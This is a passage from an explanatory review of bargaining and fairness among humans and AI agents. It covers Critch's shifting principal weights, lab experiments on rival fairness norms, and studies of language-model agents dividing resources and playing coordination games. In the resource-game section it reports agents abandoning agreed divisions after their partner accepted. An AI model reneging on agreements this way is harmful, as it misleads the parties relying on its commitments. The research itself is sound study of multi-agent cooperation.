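### One machine with two principals

Torges's other option, a joint system, removes bargaining between agents altogether. The principals still have to decide how much weight the system gives to each of them. An obvious answer is to maximise a fixed weighted sum,

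w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

which the economist John Harsanyi defended in a theorem about combining individual preferences. Once the principals have agreed on w₁ and w₂, the system might seem to need nothing more.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that fixed weights can be inefficient if the principals hold different beliefs. He considers two players who know that they disagree and build a machine to act for both. Any Pareto-optimal policy must judge each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs. It must also change the weights over time, in proportion to how well each player's beliefs predict what the machine observes. After an observation o, the new weights are therefore proportional to

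w₁ × P₁(o) and w₂ × P₂(o)

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the players had given to o.

Adding a third concert shows the effect. Suppose the machine can send the players to Bach, Stravinsky or a mixed programme, with payoffs of (4, 1), (2, 2) and (3.5, 1.75) respectively. The players agree to count player 2's payoff twice. The weighted totals are then 6 for Bach, 6 for Stravinsky and 7 for the mixed programme, so a machine with fixed weights always chooses the mixed programme.

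Now suppose the machine will see tomorrow's weather before it chooses. The weather doesn't affect the concerts, but player 1 puts the chance of rain at 80% and player 2 puts it at 20%. The weights start at 1 to 2. If it rains, they become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. If it stays dry, they become 0.2 to 1.6, or 1 to 8.

| Weather | Weights | Bach | Stravinsky | Mixed programme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
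| Rain | 2 to 1 | 9 | 6 | 8.75 | Bach |
| Dry | 1 to 8 | 12 | 18 | 17.5 | Stravinsky |

Based on their own beliefs, player 1 expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 from this policy, and player 2 expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Both figures are higher than the 3.5 and 1.75 they would get from the mixed programme, so both players would vote to replace the fixed weights with this policy, which is in effect a bet on the weather, settled by the choice of concert.

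If the players had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights would never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) derives Harsanyi's fixed-weight sum as this special case.

Shifting weights are harder to defend once the weather is known. If the true chance of rain is 50%, the policy gives the players an average of (3, 1.5), and both would have done better with the mixed programme. They voted for the bet only because each expected to win it. Principals should arguably compare their evidence before they build such a machine, rather than have it turn their disagreement into a bet.

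Each rainy day multiplies player 1's weight relative to player 2's by 4, so five rainy days in a row multiply it by 1,024. Player 2 accepted this risk at the start because it considered so much rain extremely unlikely. After the fifth day, player 2 would have almost no influence over the machine and a strong reason to withdraw, so the agreement needs a way to prevent player 2 from leaving.

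## Human experiments with rival standards of fairness

People often have to divide gains without an agreed rule, and economists have run experiments in which more than one division seems fair. Some let people bargain or punish each other, and others only ask them what would be fair.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had pairs of people divide lottery tickets. A player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning their own prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. A pair that didn't agree in time got nothing. In such experiments, according to the Stanford lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, the players sat at separate computer terminals, where they could send proposals and write almost anything except who they were.

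The tickets made it possible to test bargaining theories without knowing how each player felt about risk. Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that each player could only win the prize or get nothing. If the prize has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, a player's expected utility equals their share of the tickets. A theory that uses only these utilities treats both players alike and predicts an even split, whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know them.

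Someone who knows both prizes can also compare the players' expected winnings in dollars. If the $20 player gets a share p of the tickets, that player expects to win 20p dollars and the other expects 5(1 − p). An even split gives them equal chances but expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. If the $20 player gets 20% of the tickets, both expect $4. The table lists the $20 player's percentage first.

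| Rule | Applied to chances of winning | Applied to expected dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | any full division | 100-0 |
| Nash | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| Egalitarian | 50-50 | 20-80 |

Two egalitarians can therefore disagree about whether to equalize chances or money. Players who don't know the prizes can't work out which division gives equal money, so telling them the prizes adds a second plausible standard.

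Roth and Murnighan varied who knew both prizes. They also varied whether the players knew what information each of them had.

| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered | Failures if players knew who had been told what | Failures if they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 50-50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50-50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50-50 and 20-80 | 19% | 33% |
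| Both players | 50-50 and 20-80 | 17% | 26% |

Agreements clustered around equal money only if the $5 player, who gains from that standard, knew both prizes. Bargaining failed most often, in 33% of cases, when only the $5 player knew both prizes but couldn't be sure whether the $20 player knew them too. Roth explains that the $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell whether this doubt was sincere or a bargaining ploy.

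The $5 players didn't gain overall from asking for more. When the players didn't know who had been told what, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms if they reached an agreement, but they also failed to agree more often, so their average payoff was unchanged. Similarly, insisting and being flexible pay equally well in the mixed equilibrium of the announcement game.

Roth also describes an earlier experiment with prizes in chips that were worth money. Players who knew how many chips their partner could win, but not what the chips were worth, still tended to split the tickets evenly. A player with fewer chips to win could have argued for equal chips, just as a player with a smaller cash prize could argue for equal money. But this argument apparently had little effect, so a measure that both players can calculate doesn't automatically become a standard of fairness.

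Two of the conditions repeated a 1979 experiment by Roth and Malouf and gave similar results. Either neither player knew both prizes or both players did, and everyone was aware of which was the case. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, still described the questions these experiments raise for bargaining theory as unresolved.

### Expectations that sustain themselves

Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tested whether experience could lead people to either of the two standards. Their players had prizes of $40 and $10, so a 20-80 split again gave equal expected money. Each player first stated a demand. If the demands were incompatible, each then chose between repeating their demand and accepting the other's offer. If both repeated, both got nothing.

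Each player played 25 games. In two of the three groups, the first 15 were against a computer that the players believed was a person. The computer steered one group towards 20-80 and the other towards 50-50. The third group, a control, played only against people. In the last ten games, everyone played members of their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

| Group | $40 player's average share when they agreed | Failures in the last ten games |
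|---|---|---|
| Steered towards 20-80 | 27% | 9 of 50 |
| Control | 43% | 15 of 50 |
| Steered towards 50-50 | 50% | 9 of 50 |

The differences between the groups persisted through the last ten games. Players who expected opponents to insist on equal money kept meeting opponents who did, so they had no reason to change. The steered groups also reached agreement more often than the control group, but with only ten people in each group, this difference wasn't statistically significant.

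Roth and Schoumaker's experiment resembles self-play because they didn't pair people from different groups. In the human equivalent of cross-play, a $40 player used to 50-50 splits would have bargained with a $10 player used to 20-80 splits, and each would have expected the other to give in.

### When two fair-minded people cannot agree

Rival standards can also arise when people have contributed different amounts. In *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012) studied an ultimatum game in which the two players first work to produce the money they divide. Under an equality norm, each player gets half, while under an equity norm, each gets a share proportional to their effort.

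Winter and colleagues model a player who accepts a share x but feels entitled to N as having the utility

x − k × max(N − x, 0)

where k measures the player's commitment to the norm. Rejection has a utility of 0, so the player needs a share of at least kN/(1 + k). Two players can agree only if the shares they need add up to no more than 1.

If the proposer and responder follow the same norm, the shares they feel entitled to add up to 100%, so they can always agree. But suppose the proposer did 80% of the work and believes in equity, while the responder believes in equality. With k = 9, the proposer needs 72% and the responder needs 45%, so no division satisfies both. With k = 2, they need only 53% and 33%, so they can reach a deal.

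If they swap norms, the proposer feels entitled to half and the responder to 20%, so they can agree no matter how committed they are to those norms. The trained agents' scores in the asymmetric Coin Game also depended on which player held which standard.

Winter and colleagues found widespread conflict between players who followed different norms. They identified egoists, followers of equity and equality, and "cherry pickers", presumably so called because they favour whichever norm suits them.

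### Punishment in unequal groups

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a project that benefits everyone. Each does best by contributing nothing, but the group does best if all contribute fully. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) let players punish each other and compared groups whose members benefited equally from the project with groups whose members benefited unequally.

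In an unequal group, players can disagree about whether everyone should contribute the same or those who benefit more should contribute more. Nikiforakis and colleagues found that punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment in these groups, which could start a feud. The possibility of a feud helped sustain cooperation, but the losses from feuding cancelled out all the efficiency gains from the extra cooperation.

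This comparison doesn't show that people punish others for following a different norm. A player punished for free-riding may retaliate too. Unequal benefits can also affect cooperation in other ways, for example by making the game more confusing or contributions harder to coordinate.

In *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of disagreement from that of inequality. They asked 192 people what each member of an unequal group should contribute, then sorted them into groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 units and could contribute any number of them. For each unit anyone contributed, one member received 0.75 units and the other two received 0.5 each.

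About a fifth of participants held each of the three most common views. The earnings in the table follow from the rules of the game.

| View | High-return member contributes | Each low-return member contributes | High-return member earns | Each low-return member earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes fully | 20 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Everyone earns the same | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| A mixture of the two | 15 | 10 | 31.25 | 27.5 |
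| (Nobody contributes) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The two low-return members each earn 30 whether they both contribute 10 or both contribute 20, because the extra contributions benefit only the high-return member. Equalizing earnings therefore leaves the high-return member with 15 fewer units without helping anyone else. The utilitarian and Nash rules would both select full contributions, so some participants cared enough about equality to give up gains that would have left nobody worse off.

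Groups contributed about two-thirds of what they had on average, and those whose members disagreed contributed about as much as those whose members agreed. Otten and colleagues conclude that participants punished low contributors but didn't use punishment to impose their own norms on others. This finding is the more direct evidence on why people punish, and it suggests they do so mainly to discourage free-riding.

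What counts as a low contribution may still depend on who makes it. High-return members contributed more than low-return members (15.7 units against 12.9) but also received more punishment (0.92 units against 0.61). A likely reason is that others expected more from them.

The findings of the two experiments can both be right. Nikiforakis and colleagues compared equal groups with unequal ones, whereas all of Otten and colleagues' groups were unequal. Inequality itself could have caused some of the feuds in the earlier experiment. Disagreement might also do more damage when people know about it. Otten and colleagues didn't tell participants what the others in their group considered fair, and about 60% assumed that the others shared exactly their own view.

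Participants in the 2012 experiment could not talk to each other. In a later experiment with unequal groups, Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair varied whether people could talk before they could punish. Groups that could punish first were less likely to agree on contributions once they could talk.

### Which compromises people endorse

None of these experiments directly tests whether people prefer the outcome with the largest sum or the largest product. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked US adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health-policy proposals affecting three groups. The benefits included shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits and longer lives.

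One example has three groups of 33 people and three proposals to reduce the cost of a medical visit.

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The utilitarian rule selects the second proposal and the Nash product selects the third. Moore and colleagues tested 18 scenarios in which the rules selected different proposals, each in four versions. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 responses. In one condition, participants saw only the numbers. In the others, they also saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, a chart whose volumes represented the products, or both.

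| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |

People favoured the product even when the chart represented the sum, so the charts don't seem to have simply pushed them towards one rule. The charts did make the task easier. When both rules selected the same proposal, only 42% of responses without charts matched it, compared with 64% to 76% with charts. Random guessing would have matched it 33% of the time.

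However, these scenarios can't show that people favour the Nash product in particular. The groups were equally large and every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, so, ties aside, the two rules disagree only when the sum selects 101 for two groups and 1 for the third, while the product selects 51 for everyone. A participant who wanted an equal division would then make the same choice as one who wanted the largest product.

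Moore and colleagues found the same preference for the product over the sum in scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101. Participants also preferred proposals selected by the product to those selected by the egalitarian minimum or by a sum with a penalty for inequality. These tests are better evidence for the Nash product specifically. However, participants were judging as outsiders with nothing to lose, and the word "compromise" may have led them to favour proposals that every group could accept.

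The choice of rule mattered much more in some kinds of decisions than in others. The sum and product gave different results in 17% of the random scenarios and 15% of cases in a dataset of moral dilemmas, but in only about 1% of cases in two other datasets.

### Differences between people and trained agents

People's expectations limit how many standards they need to consider when they bargain. The lottery players could have divided their tickets in many ways, but their agreements clustered around two divisions. Roth and Schoumaker suggest that these shared expectations come largely from earlier experience. Separately trained agents, like the LOLA agents in the concert game, may share no such experience.

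People can also change their minds while they interact. By the end of Otten and colleagues' experiment, a third of the participants who initially favoured equal contributions or equal earnings had changed their view, as had 81% of those who started with another view. An amTFT agent with a single welfare function can't change its standard of fairness after deployment, and letting such agents talk would not help unless their policies allow a message to change their target.

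Agents may be less prone to feuds than people, though, because an amTFT agent doesn't retaliate against a punishment that lowers the punisher's own reward, as in the asymmetric Coin Game. People often resent a punishment they consider unjustified, even if the punisher also loses something, and may retaliate out of resentment.

It is less clear whether builders would choose standards as impartially as Otten and colleagues' participants did. High-return and low-return members gave similar answers about fair contributions, both before they knew their roles and after ten rounds. The lottery players had more to gain from their choice of standard, and equal money became a common outcome only when the player it favoured had the information needed to ask for it. A company that trains a negotiator usually knows which side its agent will be on, so it is more like the $5 player.

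## Language-model agents dividing gains

Large language models may be less likely than agents trained from scratch to end up with mismatched standards of cooperation. They have learned from vast amounts of human writing, some of it about fairness, so two of them might start with the same idea of a reasonable division. If they don't, they might agree on one by talking before they act.

If the agents still fail to cooperate, they may disagree about what is fair, they may not have told each other what they needed, or one may have tried to get more for itself. Few experiments were designed to distinguish these causes.

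### Equal splits and unequal needs

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents share a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that required particular combinations of resources and earned it points. Each agent could send the other up to five messages, and then both made their purchases at the same time. If they asked for more of a resource than the pool contained, both got nothing for that round.

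The researchers paired each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, with itself and with the other two, for a total of 720 games of four rounds each. They kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information, so any failure had to come from the interaction.

In 12.5% of the 2,880 rounds, both agents asked for the same quantity of a resource, and 48.8% of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. In an invented example of how an equal split can waste points, the pool contains 6 wood and 6 stone. Agent 1 has a project that needs 4 wood and 2 stone, and agent 2 has one that needs 2 wood and 4 stone, both worth 50 points. Each agent also has a smaller project that needs 3 of each resource and is worth 20. If they split the pool equally, each can complete only the smaller project, so they earn 40 points in total instead of 100.

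| Division | Agent 1 takes | Agent 2 takes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 wood, 3 stone | 3 wood, 3 stone | 20, 20 |
| By need | 4 wood, 2 stone | 2 wood, 4 stone | 50, 50 |

Two agents that both believe in equal shares coordinate perfectly here but lose 60 of the 100 points they could have had. The utilitarian, Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all select the division by need, because they depend on payoffs. An equal split depends only on quantities, so agents can agree on it without knowing anything about each other's projects. The lottery players who didn't know each other's prizes split their tickets evenly for much the same reason.

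The 48.8% figure for equal splits is close to the rate for all rounds, about 48% of which fell short of the best joint outcome. But in a third of the rounds that fell short, the agents had asked for more than the pool contained. Among rounds where the requests fit within the pool, only about 38% fell short. So if equal splits rarely exceeded the supply, they fell short somewhat more often than other feasible divisions.

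The agents also rarely used turn-taking, which the Nash rule selects in the concert game. In some scenarios the best joint plan favoured one agent, so the agents could have shared the gains by taking turns earning more. But the higher earner changed from one round to the next in only 16.3% of cases, and kept changing through all four rounds in only 2.2% of games.

### What talking repairs

Pairs of agents earned much more when they could talk. When their projects conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63% of the best joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that couldn't. When the projects were fully compatible, the figures were 87% and 57%.

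Yao, Zou and Hawkins then tested whether missing information caused the remaining failures. They ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both agents could see all the projects from the start.

| | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the best joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds that exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with a suboptimal equal split | 5.0% | 1.7% |
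| Rounds that reached the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Suboptimal divisions that the agents repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds in which an agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

After the agents saw the projects, suboptimal equal splits almost disappeared. This suggests that they had split equally because they didn't know enough to do better, since agents committed to equal quantities would have kept splitting equally.

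Broken agreements, by contrast, were about as common as before. In some cases, the agent that had proposed a division ignored it when buying and worked out a new one. In others, an agent switched to a more rewarding purchase after its partner had accepted the plan. The second pattern looks selfish, but Yao, Zou and Hawkins say more work is needed to distinguish such breakdowns from deliberate defection.

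Normative disagreement is an unlikely explanation for most of these failures. The researchers generated scenarios in which both agents could earn the same maximum alone and the best joint plan could favour either of them equally. In a game this close to symmetric, different impartial rules would divide the gains in much the same way.

That may also be why different models worked well together. At the highest level of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the best joint reward as a pair, while pairs of the same model earned 63.7% and 68.2%. Independently trained LOLA agents had done much worse in cross-play than in self-play. The mixed pair earned more mainly by avoiding excessive demands. It reached the best joint outcome in 34.4% of rounds, slightly less often than two copies of GPT-5 mini. The researchers didn't test the developers' flagship models, and newer models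 have appeared since.

### Equal restraint between unequal buyers

Equal treatment can also serve as the target of a conditional cooperator. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave Gemini Pro agents a version of the Cournot game, in which competitors choose quantities that together determine the price. Here we can think of the agents as buyers. Agent i chooses a quantity xᵢ of a good that it values at bᵢ per unit, and the price per unit equals the total quantity. Its payoff is

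xᵢ × (bᵢ − x₁ − x₂)

When both agents value the good at 15 and each buys the amount that is best for itself given the other's purchase, both buy 5 and gain 25. If both buy 3.75, the price falls and each gains about 28.1. In one game, both agents began at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, the other bought 5, and when they then cut it to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

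These agents behaved much like the conditional cooperators in earlier experiments, but they had help from their prompts. Yao, Chen and Zhang print a prompt for their other game, in which agents bid for network capacity, that tells the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents prompted only to maximise their total payoff over several rounds changed their choices very slowly.

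The agents couldn't talk and didn't know how much their partner valued the good. In their written reasoning, they assumed their partner valued it as much as they did, and they judged fairness by whether the two bought matching quantities. They kept buying similar quantities while the valuations were close, but switched abruptly to nearly their best replies once the gap was large. The researchers model this as a limit on how much payoff an agent will sacrifice to match its partner, but they don't report the gap at which the switch occurred or how many games they ran.

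Judging by the payoffs, the switch may have an explanation other than selfishness taking over from fairness. Suppose agent 1 values the good at 15 and agent 2 at 12.

| Pattern of play | Quantities | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Best replies | 6, 3 | 36, 9 |
| Equal quantities | 3.5, 3.5 | 28, 17.5 |
| Each buys a fifth less than with best replies | 4.8, 2.4 | 37.4, 11.5 |
| Largest total payoff | 7.5, 0 | 56.3, 0 |

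Agent 1 loses by agreeing to equal quantities, which can never give it more than 28.1. Best replies give it more than that when agent 2's valuation is below about 14.1, so even an agent that wanted to cooperate would have reason to reject this target.

Both agents would still gain if each bought a fifth less. To find that bargain, they would have had to learn each other's valuations and stop equating cooperation with equal quantities. The experiment doesn't show which of these was the obstacle. With full information, the agents could also have started to disagree about what counts as cooperation, since the utilitarian rule would have agent 1 buy everything and leave agent 2 with nothing.

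### Language models in Bach or Stravinsky

The concert game leaves less room for misunderstanding, because both players know the options and the payoffs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 played repeated Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round, whereas people typically take turns.

This inflexibility would have lowered GPT-4's score against a partner that insisted on taking turns. As player 1 in the concert game, for example, GPT-4 would have averaged 2 points instead of 3.

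GPT-4 coordinated significantly better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This suggests that its stubbornness came partly from failing to consider its partner, and not only from favoring its own preferred outcome. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and has released several successors since.

Talking seems to help agents less in Bach or Stravinsky than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared agents that could and couldn't exchange messages, and found that messages consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky, agents that could talk coordinated only slightly better as the game went on, and less well overall than agents that couldn't. This evidence is weak because the results varied widely between models and languages,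 and the researchers ran fewer games of Bach or Stravinsky to save computing costs.

This is still compatible with the large benefit of talking in the resource game, where the agents had private projects to tell each other about. Two concert-goers who already know the payoffs have nothing to discuss except who should give way, and each can use its messages to insist.

The largest recent test is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games over 51,906 trials. The models played copies of themselves, each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, between 62% and 85%. But these rates combine several coordination games, so they don't show whether newer models take turns in Bach or Stravinsky or let one side have its way.

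Affonso also included a demand game, in which each player names a share and gets it only if the two demands total no more than 100%. When different models played each other, their demands clustered between 32% and 51%. Two agents that each demand 40% both get their share, but they leave a fifth of the gains unclaimed. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less, so a builder can't use an agent's willingness to cooperate to predict how it will divide gains.

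### Concessions, fair trades and extraction

People and language models can earn similar amounts while bargaining in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three players trade coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours, so players could gain by trading chips they valued less for chips they valued more.

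The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, then repeated them with separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent, a program written for this game, estimates the other players' values from the trades they accept and reject, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

| Players | Typical proposal | Share of the largest possible gains |
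|---|---|---|
| People | about one chip for one chip | 54–69% |
| GPT-4o | gives more chips than it asks for | similar to people |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | gives more chips than it asks for | 42–45% |
| Bayesian agents | asks for more chips than it gives | 74–80% |

The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their proposals. The language models made generous offers that other copies of the same model readily accepted, including some that would have lost the proposer money. They often gave away chips that they later needed for a better trade.

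People who traded chips one for one also used equal quantities as a stand-in for equal gains. Suppose a buyer values a blue chip at $0.90, the seller values it at $0.45, and both value a green chip at $0.50. Swapping the blue chip for a green one gives the buyer a gain of $0.40 and the seller only $0.05. Players who didn't know each other's values could see that they were trading equal numbers of chips, but not that their gains were unequal.

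Qian and colleagues never mixed the three types of player. They warn that more aggressive negotiators could exploit a language model's habit of conceding. This seems plausible, but their games didn't test it. Both language models were released in May 2024, and newer models may bargain differently.

In a more recent test, models reached agreements easily, but the agreements were rarely good. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) analyses 160 negotiation tasks between buyers and sellers. It counts a deal as efficient if the total gain is close to the largest possible, and as fair if the Nash product is at least 0.20. The Nash product multiplies the two sides' gains, each measured as a fraction of the largest possible total. An even split of that total scores 0.25, and an efficient deal can count as fair even if one side gets only about 28% of the gains.

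Claude reached efficient deals in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but only 8.5% of Claude's deals and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and fair. Claude's efficient deals were therefore more often lopsided. The test applies the researchers' standard of fairness to the outcome, so it can't show whether the negotiators disagreed about fairness or one of them bargained harder.

### Selfish play and binding agreements

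Selfish play is easier to identify in experiments where the cooperative outcome is obvious. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. It instructed the models to maximise their own points and ran every combination of them three times in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game.

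All the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected when they played a game only once with no added mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players, and also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to better-performing models. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

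| Mechanism | Average across all pairings | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past play | 0.32 | – |
| The same, with a record of earlier partners' play too | 0.23 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

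Contracts were more reliable at securing cooperation than at dividing the gains evenly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". With repeated play, the averages were much closer, from 0.50 for GPT-4o to 0.65 for the same Gemini model.

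In most games, the agents unanimously approved at least one proposed contract 70–90% of the time. The trust game was an exception, and it is the only one of the four in which the players have different roles. The agents may have disagreed about how to treat unequal players, but most models also had trouble writing a contract that would make cooperation stable in this game, so their proposals may just have been poor.

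The models' reasoning almost never cited social norms or an aversion to inequality. The Gemini Pro agents in the Cournot game did reason about fairness, but they had a different prompt. A model that absorbed human norms in training therefore won't necessarily apply them once its principal tells it to maximise its own payoff.

Changing the model can affect cooperation as much as changing the prompt. In Affonso's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o Mini, an older small model from OpenAI, cooperated 50.3% of the time. If a company upgraded the model behind its negotiating agent and kept the same instructions, the agent could stop cooperating.

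Unfamiliar partners make cooperation harder too. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams built agents on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. With new partners in new scenarios, the agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Smith and colleagues decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative, partly to avoid comparing different people's welfare. An agent could therefore have received a low score for following a different reasonable standard.

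### Agents with different fairness instructions

No published experiment seems to have paired language-model agents instructed to follow different fairness rules. The closest is *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), which simulates a hospital emergency. Two agents, running on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, debated for three rounds how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing hours among eight patients. One agent could consult documents about an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other either had no framework or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need.

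Chaki and colleagues found that the agent with an ethical framework partly moderated its biased partner, and that the final joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. They describe the agents as having opposing ethical frameworks, but no utilitarian agent negotiated with an egalitarian one. Their results show how a principled agent deals with bias, which is easier to dismiss than a rival principle.

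Even agents with an explicit framework didn't follow it consistently. Researchers would therefore have to check that each agent applies its own rule when deciding alone before they test two rival rules.

The concert game would be a simple setting for the test. One agent's instructions would contain the utilitarian rule and the other's the egalitarian rule, and both would see all the payoffs, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. Each agent would also have to play both roles. Under the egalitarian rule, both players go to Stravinsky, where player 1 gets half of what it could get at Bach. An agent that defends this rule only as player 2 is pursuing its own payoff, while one that also defends it as player 1 has a standard that its partner may not share.
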